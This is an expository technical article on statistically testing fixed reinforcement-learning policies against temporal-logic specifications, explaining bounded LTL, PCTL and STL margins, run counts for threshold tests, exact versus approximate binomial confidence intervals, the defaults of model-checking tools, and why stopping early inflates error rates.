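# Statistical testing of learned policies against temporal-logic specifications in random environments

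## What does it mean for a learned policy to satisfy a temporal-logic specification?

A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent has observed so far. Reinforcement learning produces such rules by trial and error, usually as neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will behave over a few hundred steps. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating which events must occur over those steps, which must not, and in what order. In statistical testing, a tester runs the policy many times, checks each run against a temporal-logic formula, and infers from the number of successes how often the policy would satisfy the formula in the long run.

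A robot crossing a building must reach a goal within 200 steps without touching a hazard. The floor is slippery and people walk about, so even a good policy sometimes fails. The operator therefore requires success with probability at least 0.95, and accepts a risk of at most 5% that the test approves a policy that doesn't meet this requirement. The 0.95 applies to the policy and the 5% to the test, so the operator could tighten either without changing the other.

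### From a decision process to a chain of chance events

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins and colleagues, 2012) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function τ and a labelling. τ(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The labelling specifies which basic facts hold in each state, and for the robot the possible facts are "hazard" and "goal". If the robot starts from a random place, the model can include an extra initial state whose only transition moves the robot to a randomly chosen starting place.

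An MDP on its own gives no answer to the question "how probable is success?", because nothing in it determines which action the agent takes. The policy fills the gap. Verification papers call it a scheduler, strategy or adversary, and write σ(s, a) for the probability that it chooses action a in state s. Multiplying the two gives

P(s, a, s′) = σ(s, a) · τ(s, a, s′),

and the result is a Markov chain, a process that chance alone governs. Suppose that in one corridor the direct route slips the robot into a hazard with probability 0.1 and a detour does so with probability 0.01. A policy that goes direct 30% of the time and takes the detour otherwise hits the hazard at this point with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. The choice has disappeared into the arithmetic.

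In the chain, the probability of any finite stretch of behaviour is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Adding up the probabilities of all the stretches that end in success gives p, the probability that this policy satisfies the specification in this environment. A run (one execution, long enough to settle whether the specification held) therefore yields 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes each run as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a coin whose bias the tester does not know. The 200 steps within a run can depend on one another in complicated ways without affecting this, because each run contributes only a single yes or no.

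Every run must have the same probability p of satisfying the specification. The policy therefore has to stay frozen, because if it keeps learning between runs, p drifts and there is no single number to estimate. The environment also has to stay the same, and nothing can carry over from one run to the next.

This description also applies to neural networks, with two small complications. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) surveys work in which the network maps an observation to a probability for each action and the agent takes the most probable action. Sampling an action from those probabilities instead would give a different policy, with its own p. Recurrent networks also carry a memory from step to step. The chain still exists, but each of its states combines an environment state with the contents of the memory,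 because the next action depends on both.

### Deciding a single run

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes the order of events along one sequence of states. Some of its formulas concern what happens in an infinite future, which a finite run may never settle. Testers therefore mostly use a bounded version, in which every temporal operator carries a step limit n:

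- F≤n φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some step from 0 to n.
- G≤n φ ("always"): φ holds at every step from 0 to n.
- φ U≤n ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step from 0 to n, and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators combine with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The robot's task becomes

¬hazard U≤200 goal.

With the limit cut from 200 to 5, whole runs fit on a line, and one can decide them by hand.

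| Run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Verdict | Earliest step that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | free | free | free | goal | hazard | free | satisfied | 3 |
| B | free | free | hazard | free | goal | goal | violated | 2 |
| C | free | free | free | free | free | free | violated | 5 |

Run A succeeds at step 3, so the hazard at step 4 doesn't affect the result. Requiring the robot to stay safe after it arrives takes a different formula, F≤5 goal ∧ G≤5 ¬hazard, which run A violates. Run B fails at step 2 because the robot touches a hazard before reaching the goal, and reaching the goal later doesn't change that. Run C avoids every hazard but fails because it doesn't reach the goal by step 5, the last step allowed. Under the real limit of 200 steps, run C would still be undecided at step 5.

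A simulator can stop a run as soon as the run so far determines whether the formula holds. Henriques and colleagues call the part of the run up to that point the minimal sufficient prefix. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), use the same rule for "until" formulas. They extend the run until the right-hand side becomes true, the left-hand side becomes false, or time runs out.

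The definitions differ in one detail. Younes and Simmons require the left-hand side to hold only before the moment of arrival, whereas the formal definition in Henriques and colleagues requires it to hold at that moment too. A robot that arrives in a goal cell that is also a hazard therefore passes under the first definition and fails under the second. The two agree as long as no cell carries both labels, which a tester should check before counting passes and failures.

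### A formula about a run and a requirement on a policy

The formula ¬hazard U≤200 goal is true or false of a run. It is not yet something that a policy can satisfy, since the same policy produces runs of both kinds. The requirement on the policy needs a second layer, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) supplies it. In the notation of Younes (2004), in *“Black-Box” Probabilistic Verification*, the robot's full requirement reads

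P≥0.95 [ ¬hazard U≤200 goal ].

The part in brackets is a path formula, which a run satisfies or violates. The whole expression is a state formula, which holds in the initial state if the probability p that a run starting there satisfies the path formula is at least the threshold θ, here 0.95. A policy therefore satisfies the specification when p ≥ θ in the chain it induces. Whether this holds is a fixed fact about the policy, although the outcome of a single run is random, and so is the tester's verdict, which is based on a limited number of runs.

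PCTL also allows one probability requirement inside another. An operator might require that, at every step before the goal, the robot have at least a 0.9 chance of reaching a charger within ten steps. To decide whether a single run satisfies this requirement, the tester has to estimate a probability in each state the run visits and may get it wrong. Younes and Simmons adapt their test to allow for these errors, but the adapted test needs more runs. The robot's formula has no nesting, so a tester can decide every run without error.

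A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how narrowly a run satisfied or violated its specification. Signal temporal logic (STL), which goes back to *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004), replaces labels such as "hazard" with conditions on measured quantities. A typical example, from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, requires a signal always to stay below 6 in absolute value and, within 600 time units of a trigger, to drop below 1 and remain there for at least 300. Because such conditions are numerical, it is possible to measure how close a run came to failing them. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines several measures of how far a trajectory is from satisfying or violating a formula, in space and in time. In the usual spatial version, the margin is positive if the run satisfies the formula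 and negative if it doesn't. If the robot ends well inside the goal area but once passed a hazard at 10 centimetres, its margin is 10 centimetres, because the worst moment of the run determines the margin.

Margins help to find weak spots and guide training, but the average margin can't replace p. A policy with a margin of +1 metre in 90% of its runs and −0.5 metres in the rest has an average margin of 0.85 metres, but its p is 0.9, below the threshold of 0.95. A policy with a margin of 0.1 metres in every run has a much lower average, but its p is 1.

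### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that a learned controller "meets the specification" can mean that this particular policy has p ≥ θ, that some policy in this environment has p ≥ θ, or that the training method reliably produces policies with p ≥ θ. These claims require different evidence, and they differ even in what counts as one observation.

Each run of a given policy is one observation, and how the policy was produced does not matter. In an early study of this problem, *Probabilistic plan verification through acceptance sampling*, Younes and Musliner (2002) worked with plans generated by a heuristic planner. They borrowed from industrial quality control the aim of limiting both the share of good plans rejected and the share of bad plans accepted.

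Whether any policy can meet the threshold is a property of the environment, and it depends on whether the largest attainable p is at least θ. Henriques and colleagues use a formula that describes something undesirable and ask whether its probability stays at or below θ under every policy. Their algorithm starts from random actions, samples runs, reinforces the actions that occur often in runs that satisfy the formula, and then tests the resulting policy in the ordinary way. If that policy exceeds θ, the bound does not hold for every policy, up to the error of the final test. If it doesn't, the search may have missed a better policy, and the algorithm can start again. Finding one policy with p ≥ 0.95 therefore proves that the robot's task is feasible, but failing to find one, even a hundred times, does not prove that none exists. Henriques and colleagues argue that repeated failures raise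 confidence exponentially, but this requires every restart to have some minimum chance of finding a good policy if one exists, and that chance is hard to know in a large environment.

There are too many policies to enumerate. On a floor of 100 cells with four actions in each, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, policies even if we count only those that always take the same action in the same cell. The answer can also depend on which policies are allowed. A risky shortcut may be the robot's best chance with ten steps left but foolish with 150 left, so the best policy may have to count steps. Henriques and colleagues search only among memoryless policies, which cannot count steps unless the state includes a clock.

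The reliability of a training method is different from the reliability of any one policy it produces. Training depends on random initial weights and randomly collected experience, so each new random seed yields another policy with another p. To assess the method, one observation is therefore one complete training run. Ten thousand test runs of a single trained robot estimate that robot's p precisely, but they count as a sample of one for the method that trained it. Averaging over seeds can also mislead. If nine seeds give p = 1 and the tenth gives p = 0.5, the average is 0.95, even though one robot in ten is unfit for use.

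### Why sample at all

With a complete model and a fixed policy, a computer can calculate p without simulation by solving equations over all the states. This becomes difficult when there are many states. If a robot shares a floor of 100 cells with ten people, and each of the eleven can be in any cell, there are 100^11 = 10^22 joint positions.

Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, timed their sampling tool against PRISM, a model checker that worked on the whole state space. They ran both on one workstation, using the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which n philosophers share n forks and each needs two to eat. With three philosophers the model had 770 states, and PRISM took 0.4 seconds while sampling took 35. With 20 philosophers PRISM took 137 seconds and sampling 387. With 25 the model had about 10^24 states, and sampling was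 faster, at 531 seconds to PRISM's 2,470. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but sampling handled 100 in about two hours and twenty minutes because it never stores more than one run at a time. The sampled answers were estimates with a tolerance of 0.01, while PRISM's were exact, so on small models PRISM was both faster and more accurate. PRISM now offers sampling as well, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends it for very large models.

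Budde and colleagues treat two papers, one by Younes and Simmons and one by Hérault and colleagues, as the origin of statistical model checking, which checks probabilistic specifications by simulation and statistics. Younes and Simmons test whether p reaches θ, while Hérault and colleagues estimate p itself. Larsen and Legay (2020), in *30 years of Statistical Model Checking*, trace the basic idea further back, to work by Larsen and Skou in 1991. They also note that only a purely probabilistic system has a well-defined simulation. An MDP is not such a system until a policy determines how its actions are chosen, so the policy must be fixed before sampling begins.

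The other reason to sample is that the transition probabilities are often unknown, and sampling needs only a simulator or the physical robot. *Statistical model checking of black-box probabilistic systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) considers a system already in service, which the tester can watch but not control. Younes points out that records of such a system may end too early. A log that ends at step 120 with no hazard and no goal doesn't show whether the run would have satisfied ¬hazard U≤200 goal. Discarding such logs can bias the results, because slow runs are more likely to be cut short and also more likely to miss the deadline.

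## How many runs does it take to test one fixed policy?

In the shortest useful test, the tester runs the policy n times and accepts it only if every run satisfies the specification. Because the runs are independent, a policy with satisfaction probability p passes with probability p^n. A policy that misses the requirement has p < θ, so it passes with probability below θ^n. To keep this risk within the error level δ, the tester needs

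θ^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln θ.

For the robot, ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is 58.4, so 59 clean runs are enough. A threshold of 0.99 takes 299 clean runs, and 0.999 takes 2,995. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the number of runs is close to 3/(1 − θ), and each further nine in the threshold requires about ten times as many. Tightening the error level δ has a much smaller effect. Cutting it from 5% to 1% raises the robot's test from 59 runs to 90.

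The formula doesn't include the size of the building, the number of people in it or the architecture of the network, because these affect the number of successes only through p.

The 5% is the chance that a policy with p just below 0.95 passes the test. The chance that a passing policy is bad can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how many bad policies the operator submits.

### What a short test costs a good policy

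A policy with p = 0.99 fails a fifth as often as the operator allows. Yet it completes 59 runs without a failure with probability 0.99^59 = 0.55, so the test rejects it about 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs p of about 0.9991, or one failure in 1,150 runs, although the requirement permits one in 20.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a policy. If p is exactly 0.95, the tester should expect about three failures in 59 runs, and seven or more occur 2.7% of the time. The tester needs at least seven failures to conclude, at the 5% level, that p is below 0.95. With one to six failures, the tester can't conclude that p is above or below 0.95. Budde and colleagues include this third outcome in their general procedure, which returns "yes" if a sound confidence interval for p lies wholly above the threshold, "no" if it lies wholly below, and "unknown" otherwise.

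Good policies fare better if the test tolerates some failures, but the tester then needs more runs. A test that allows c failures in n runs accepts a policy at the threshold with probability

Σ C(n, i) · (1 − θ)^i · θ^(n−i), summed over i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to place i failures among n runs. A worse policy passes less often, so it suffices to bring this sum down to δ. With one allowed failure the sum is θ^n + n(1 − θ)θ^(n−1). For the robot it comes to 5.2% at 92 runs and just under 5% at 93. The same calculation gives the longer tests below, all of which accept a policy with p < 0.95 at most 5% of the time.

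| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of rejecting a policy with p = 0.99 | Chance of rejecting a policy with p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% | 70% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% | 45% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% | 37% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% | 30% |

An operator who also wants to keep the risk of rejecting a 0.99 policy below 5% needs 181 runs, three times the minimum. A policy with p = 0.98 still fails that test 30% of the time, because it is closer to the threshold and so takes more runs to distinguish from a bad policy.

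The tester has to fix both the number of runs and the number of allowed failures beforehand. Extending a 59-run test to 93 runs after seeing one failure is a different procedure with a higher chance of error. Adjusting a test based on its earlier results requires separate methods.

### Estimating the satisfaction probability

Some operators want to know p itself, within a precision of ±ε. The classical answer comes from Masashi Okamoto, who proved in 1959 that the share of successes p̂ in n runs satisfies

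P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Wassily Hoeffding later extended the result from yes-or-no outcomes to any bounded quantities, so the bound goes by both names. One proof uses the fact that, for any λ > 0, the quantity e^(λn(p̂ − p)) has an average of at most e^(nλ²/8). A non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its average divided by t, which here gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − λnε).

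The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where the exponent becomes −2nε². The same bound holds for underestimates. Giving each direction half of the error level means requiring e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ/2, and solving for n yields

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 18,445 runs. Halving ε quadruples the number.

The formula is convenient because it doesn't contain p, but it gives more runs than necessary because it has to hold even for a policy with p = 0.5, whose results vary most from run to run. The variance of a single run is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0475 at p = 0.95. The excess is even larger for a threshold test. Showing that p ≥ 0.95 with the one-sided Okamoto bound requires 600 clean runs, compared with 59 by direct calculation.

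Clopper and Pearson proposed an interval in 1934 that works from the binomial distribution itself. Suppose X of n runs succeed. The lower end of the interval is the value p_L at which X or more successes would have probability exactly δ/2, and the upper end is the value p_U at which X or fewer would have probability δ/2. In terms of the beta distribution, which most statistical software includes,

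p_L = B(δ/2; X, n − X + 1) and p_U = B(1 − δ/2; X + 1, n − X),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability q. If every run succeeds, p_U is 1, and if every run fails, p_L is 0.

The interval contains the true p with probability at least 1 − δ. Its lower end can exceed p only if the number of successes is so high that a result at least that high has probability below δ/2. Together, such results occur with probability at most δ/2. By the same argument, the upper end falls below p with probability at most δ/2, so the total probability of error is at most δ.

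Suppose the robot fails in 12 of 500 runs, so p̂ = 0.976. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.958 to 0.988, entirely above the threshold. The Okamoto interval for the same data is 0.976 ± 0.061. Its lower end, 0.915, is below the threshold, so we can't conclude from this interval that the policy meets the threshold.

The zero-failure test is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson method. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the lower end of the two-sided interval after n clean runs as (δ/2)^(1/n). A tester who needs only a lower bound on p can assign the whole error level to that side, which raises the bound to δ^(1/n). After 59 clean runs this bound is 0.9505, just above the robot's threshold. The lower end of the two-sided interval is 0.939 after the same 59 runs and doesn't exceed 0.95 until the 72nd, so a tester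 who relies on that interval does 13 unnecessary runs.

The number of runs the Clopper-Pearson interval needs for a given precision depends on how many of them succeed. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove that the interval is widest when exactly half of the runs succeed, so a tester can plan for that case. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Budde and colleagues report that this worst case needs 9,701 runs, a little over half of the 18,445 that Okamoto's bound requires.

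A good policy needs fewer runs because its p is far from the worst case of 0.5. By Thulin's approximate formula, about 1,920 runs give an expected total width of 0.02 if p is near 0.95. For a total width of 0.05, Thulin reports an exact requirement of 329 runs at p = 0.05, which by symmetry also holds at 0.95. Okamoto's formula gives 2,952 runs for the same width. This saving depends on guessing p, and if the true value is closer to 0.5 than the tester assumed, the interval will be wider than planned, though still valid. A tester can instead use part of the error level on a pilot sample that gives a rough range for p, and then plan the main sample for the worst value in that range.

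### Coverage, and the intervals that fall short

A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that would contain the true p if the whole test were repeated many times on the same policy. A computer can calculate it without simulation by building the interval for each possible number of successes from 0 to n, then adding the probabilities of the numbers whose intervals contain p. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every p. A tester doesn't know p, so a guarantee that holds for most values might not hold for the policy being tested.

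The interval in most textbooks, named after Abraham Wald, is unsound. It treats p̂ as if it followed a normal distribution and, for 95% confidence, takes

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If every run succeeds, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) points out. Ten successful runs would then give an interval that excludes any chance of failure, although ten runs are too few to show that the robot never fails.

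The Wald interval is also unreliable when a record contains a few failures. In 59 runs of a policy with p = 0.95, the probability of no failures is 4.8%, and the interval then excludes 0.95. The probability of exactly one failure is 15.1%, and the interval then runs from 0.9501 to 1.016, which also excludes 0.95 and extends past 1. When the rare records with very many failures are included, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 80% of the time. Nearly all of its errors make the policy look better than it is. A tester who accepted whenever the interval lay above 0.95 would pass a policy with p just below 0.95 about 20% of the time.

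Adding runs doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate the Wald interval's coverage for a success rate of 0.005, which by symmetry also describes a policy with p = 0.995. Coverage climbs to 0.945 at 591 runs, then drops to 0.792 at 592. The cause is the same as in the 59-run example. From 592 runs on, the interval computed from a single failure, which is a common outcome, no longer contains the true value. Coverage recovers to 0.948 at 953 runs, then falls to 0.852 at 954.

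Textbooks often add a condition, for example that np and n(1 − p) both be at least 5. A tester can't check this without knowing p, and it doesn't help much. Brown and colleagues show that, however large n is, some values of p meet the condition but give coverage of no more than about 0.875. With a threshold of 10 instead of 5, the figure is 0.926.

They trace the errors to two features of the binomial distribution. The number of successes is a whole number, so coverage jumps whenever a small change in p or n moves p across the end of one of the possible intervals. The distribution is also lopsided when p is near 0 or 1, so a symmetric normal curve fits it badly.

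Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval fixes the worst fault of Wald's formula. It computes the spread from each candidate value of p, not from p̂, and keeps the values for which p̂ lies within 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The interval then has a sensible width even when every run succeeds. To approximate Wilson's interval at 95% confidence, the Agresti-Coull method adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and applies Wald's formula.

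The Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals are much better than Wald's, but they are unsound because their coverage can fall below the nominal level. Thulin found that with 250 runs and p from 0.01 to 0.99, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell as low as about 0.93 for Wilson and 0.94 for Agresti-Coull. With 2,000 runs, Wilson's lowest coverage was still no higher than 0.94. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wilson's coverage fell to 0.89 at 11 runs and p = 0.95, while Agresti-Coull's never fell below 0.925.

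The Wilson interval's coverage is lowest, at about 0.84, when the policy is so good that the expected number of failures in the whole test is only 0.18. A single failure then puts the entire interval below the true p. This harms the policy's developer more than its users, since the interval understates p.

A test against a threshold can wrongly accept a policy that falls below it, and a two-sided coverage figure can hide how often this happens. In the 59-run example, the two-sided Wilson interval covers p = 0.95 about 97% of the time. But a one-sided Wilson test at the 5% level accepts the robot after 52 clean runs, and a policy just below the threshold has a 6.9% chance of completing 52 clean runs. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) finds the same weakness at 20 runs, where one-sided Wilson intervals fall well short of their nominal coverage for p near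 1. It also notes that the usual two-sided plots make the method look better.

Meggendorfer and two colleagues list Wilson's interval with a continuity correction, a small widening that allows for whole-number counts, among the sound methods. But a later paper by Budde and colleagues, including all three of them, classes it as unsound because its coverage can fall slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is near 0 or 1.

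### What the tools do by default

Most testers use their software's default interval. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of, using tool papers, documentation and, in several cases, the programs themselves.

Eight tools let the user fix the number of runs, and five of these default to a sound method. COSMOS and UPPAAL SMC use Clopper-Pearson. C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the earlier version of MODES use the Okamoto bound, which is sound but requires more runs than necessary. Of the other three, FIG uses Wilson's interval without the correction, SBIP uses a normal interval, and PRISM uses an interval based on Student's t distribution, which is similar to Wald's.

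Ten tools let the user fix the precision instead. Only two of them, Plasma Lab and SBIP, are sound, and both use the Okamoto bound. Most of the others compute an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. That rule breaks the guarantee even with a Clopper-Pearson interval, as in UPPAAL SMC, because a lucky streak narrows the interval and ends the test early. Budde and colleagues changed MODES to calculate the worst-case number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval. The survey covers the default methods in versions available in 2024, and users can often select a better method by hand.

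The same paper also tests whether unsound methods fail on ordinary models. It uses 44 benchmark problems that ask for an average reward rather than a probability. For each problem, it draws 1,000 runs, builds a nominal 95% normal interval, and repeats the procedure 5,000 times. In 10 of the 44 problems, coverage fell short of 95% by more than chance could explain, with a low of 90.8%. These shortfalls are modest, but the experiment doesn't directly test probabilities near 1, where the calculations above show larger shortfalls.

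### Are exact intervals wasteful?

Many statisticians would reject the standard by which Budde and colleagues judge these tools. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone insists on minimum coverage. Because success counts are whole numbers, a method whose coverage never falls below 95% must often have coverage well above that. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs, and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. In a comment published with the paper, Agresti and Coull also call Clopper-Pearson too conservative and prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice.

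The case for Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is that they would contain p about 95% of the time on average if p were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Thulin reports two further arguments for them. The first is that low coverage tends to occur when p is close to 0 or 1, where researchers often have no interest in the answer. The second is that many accepted methods in other parts of statistics also meet their stated level only approximately, often because they rely on an approximate model. He replies that the second argument is weak for yes-or-no data, since one can often be certain that the number of successes is binomial. Independent runs of a frozen policy in a simulator are about as certain a case as one can get.

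The first argument fails for the robot because a threshold of 0.95 or 0.999 puts the test in the region where coverage is worst, and because an average over all p includes many policies that nobody would submit for approval.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is exact and only slightly wider than approximate intervals. According to Thulin, the difference is about 1/n on average, whatever the values of p and δ. To reach a total width of 0.05, Clopper-Pearson needs about 40 more runs than the Jeffreys interval, or 329 instead of roughly 290 when p is near 0.95. For a width of 0.02, it needs about 100 extra runs in 1,900. Widening an approximate interval until it is sound usually takes more runs than using Clopper-Pearson. In Thulin's example, with p = 0.5 and a width of 0.04, Clopper-Pearson needs 186 fewer runs than a Jeffreys interval adjusted in this way. Shorter exact intervals exist, but they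 have odd properties. For example, the 90% Blyth-Still-Casella interval may extend outside the 95% interval for the same data.

A planned threshold test has almost no waste, because the tester can choose a number of runs that puts the true error just under the 5% limit. The error is 4.85% for 59 runs with no failures and 4.998% for 93 runs with one failure.

Approximate intervals are still reasonable when nobody's safety depends on a single verdict, such as when a developer tracks success rates during training. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) similarly recommends Clopper-Pearson when being conservative is essential and Wilson's interval in most practical cases. Being conservative is essential when approving a robot, because an error level of 5% that is really 7% with Wilson's method, or 20% with Wald's, undermines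 the purpose of the test.

### When each run returns a margin

If the specification is in signal temporal logic, the tester can record each run's margin as well as its verdict. The margins don't reduce the number of runs needed to show p ≥ 0.95, but they allow a stronger conclusion from the same runs.

Suppose the tester records the margins of n runs and claims that at least a share θ of future runs will reach the smallest one. Let r be the highest margin that at least a share θ of all possible runs would reach. The claim is wrong only if all n recorded margins lie above r. Each does so with probability at most θ, so the claim is wrong with probability at most θ^n. The formula is the same as for the zero-failure test, so 59 runs again suffice for θ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05.

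If the smallest of the 59 margins is 8 centimetres, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will have a margin of 8 centimetres or more. A positive margin means success, so p ≥ 0.95 with the same confidence. If the smallest margin is −3 centimetres, the only result from the zero-failure test is that the robot did not pass. But the tester can still use the margins to say, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of future runs will either succeed or fall short by no more than 3 centimetres.

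Using the second-smallest margin corresponds to allowing one failure and requires 93 runs. Using the third-smallest corresponds to allowing two failures and requires 124, and the rest of the table of failure allowances follows the same pattern. The tester must choose which of these order statistics to use before seeing the data, because switching to the second-smallest margin after finding the smallest disappointing is another way of reacting to the data.

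For a tester who wants to choose the margin afterwards, Budde and colleagues discuss an inequality due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW). Write F(x) for the probability that a run has a margin of at most x, and F̂(x) for the observed share. Then

P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

This is Okamoto's two-sided bound, except that it holds for all margins x at once. With 738 runs and 95% confidence, every observed share lies within 0.05 of its true value, so the tester can check as many margins as desired. Establishing only the single claim p ≥ 0.95 takes far fewer runs, since 59 without a failure are enough.

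Budde and colleagues use the DKW inequality mainly to bound averages. An average margin needs such a bound because rare, extreme runs can make a normal interval unreliable. In one of their examples, one run in a thousand has an enormous value and accounts for the whole average. A sample of 500 runs contains no such run about 61% of the time, so a nominal 95% normal interval covers the true average only 39% of the time. DKW and Hoeffding's general inequality avoid this problem, but only if the tester knows lower and upper bounds on the margin.

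The scenario approach reaches the same numbers from optimisation. A designer chooses some quantities by solving an optimisation problem in which every sampled run adds one constraint, and wants to know how often a new run would violate the solution. If the problem is convex and has d quantities to choose, the probability that new runs violate the solution more than a share 1 − θ of the time is at most

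Σ C(n, i) · (1 − θ)^i · θ^(n−i), summed over i = 0 to d − 1.

Finding the highest margin that all sampled runs reach is such a problem with d = 1. Its solution is the smallest sampled margin, and the sum reduces to θ^n, giving the zero-failure test again. With two quantities, such as the lowest and highest speed reached, the sum is the same as for a test that allows one failure, and the designer needs 93 runs. The approach is useful for choices more complicated than a single cut-off, but it can't support stronger conclusions from yes-or-no data than the binomial distribution allows. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that one scenario-based method for estimating probabilities gives a weaker version of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

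Conformal prediction appears to need far fewer runs. If n recorded runs and one new run come independently from the same policy and environment, the new run is equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 runs are ranked by margin. The probability that it ranks strictly below all the others is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 recorded runs, the new run's margin is at least as large as the smallest recorded margin with probability at least 19/20 = 0.95.

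Nineteen runs suffice here because the claim is weaker. The 0.95 is a probability for one further run, averaged over repetitions of the whole experiment, including the draw of the 19 recorded runs. It doesn't imply that this particular policy has p ≥ 0.95. A policy with p = 0.9 produces 19 successful runs in a row 13.5% of the time, and its next run still succeeds with probability 0.9. An acceptance test that required 19 successful runs in a row would pass a policy just below the robot's threshold 38% of the time. If the tester instead wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will reach the smallest margin among the recorded runs, the condition is again θ^n ≤ δ, which requires 59 runs.

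The weaker guarantee suits a different task, monitoring a single run in progress. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) addresses monitors that see the beginning of a run and predict whether the rest will satisfy the formula. The recorded runs then supply prediction errors instead of margins, and the ranking argument bounds the likely error of the next prediction, however poor the predictor is. The symmetry holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Every method in this section makes that assumption, which *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) sets out to relax.

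## Can testing stop as soon as the results look clear?

Suppose the robot fails once in its 59-run test. A 93-run test allows one failure, so the tester adds 34 runs. If the robot fails again, the tester extends the test to 124 runs, which allows two failures. Each of these tests on its own accepts a policy just below the 0.95 threshold at most 5% of the time, but a tester who moves from one to the next gives such a policy several chances to pass.

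The policy completes 59 clean runs with probability 4.8%. It passes at 93 runs instead if it fails exactly once in the first 59 runs and never in the next 34, which has probability 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 2.6%. Together, these make the risk of a false pass about 7.5%. The risk rises to 9.3% if the tester is willing to continue to 124 runs, 10.6% at 153 and 11.7% at 181.

One way to stop as soon as the results look clear is to recompute a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound after every run and accept once it exceeds 0.95. With no failures, the bound first exceeds 0.95 at run 59, with one failure at run 93, and so on. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, note that companies often monitor online experiments this way, although statisticians have long known that it inflates the error rate.

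Stopping early is harmless when the remaining runs cannot change the verdict. If a policy must succeed in all 59 planned runs to pass, the tester can stop at the first failure. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview*, describe the same shortcut for acceptance, where the tester stops once there are enough successes to pass. This saves few runs with a good policy, because a test that allows four failures in 181 runs still needs 177 successes before acceptance is certain.

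### Why the guarantee fails

The guarantee of a 95% interval applies to each sample size separately. The interval at 100 runs contains p with probability at least 0.95, and so does the interval at 200 runs, but the probability that both contain p can be lower. A tester who looks at the data to decide when to stop needs the intervals at all sample sizes to contain p simultaneously with probability at least 0.95.

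Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem with a tiny MDP. The only action in the start state leads to a second state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. The only action in the second state always leads to the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal from the start state is p.

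The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the observed share of successes p̂ strays from p over an endless series of runs. With probability 1, the gap between them returns again and again to about

√(2p(1 − p) · ln ln n / n).

The half-width of an ordinary confidence interval shrinks like a constant divided by √n. Since ln ln n grows without limit, the gap exceeds the half-width infinitely often. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some values of p and δ, the Hoeffding, Bernstein and Clopper-Pearson intervals each miss p at some sample size with probability 1. In the robot example, a tester who could keep sampling indefinitely would eventually pass a policy at exactly 0.95, and would pass policies slightly below it with probability close to 1.

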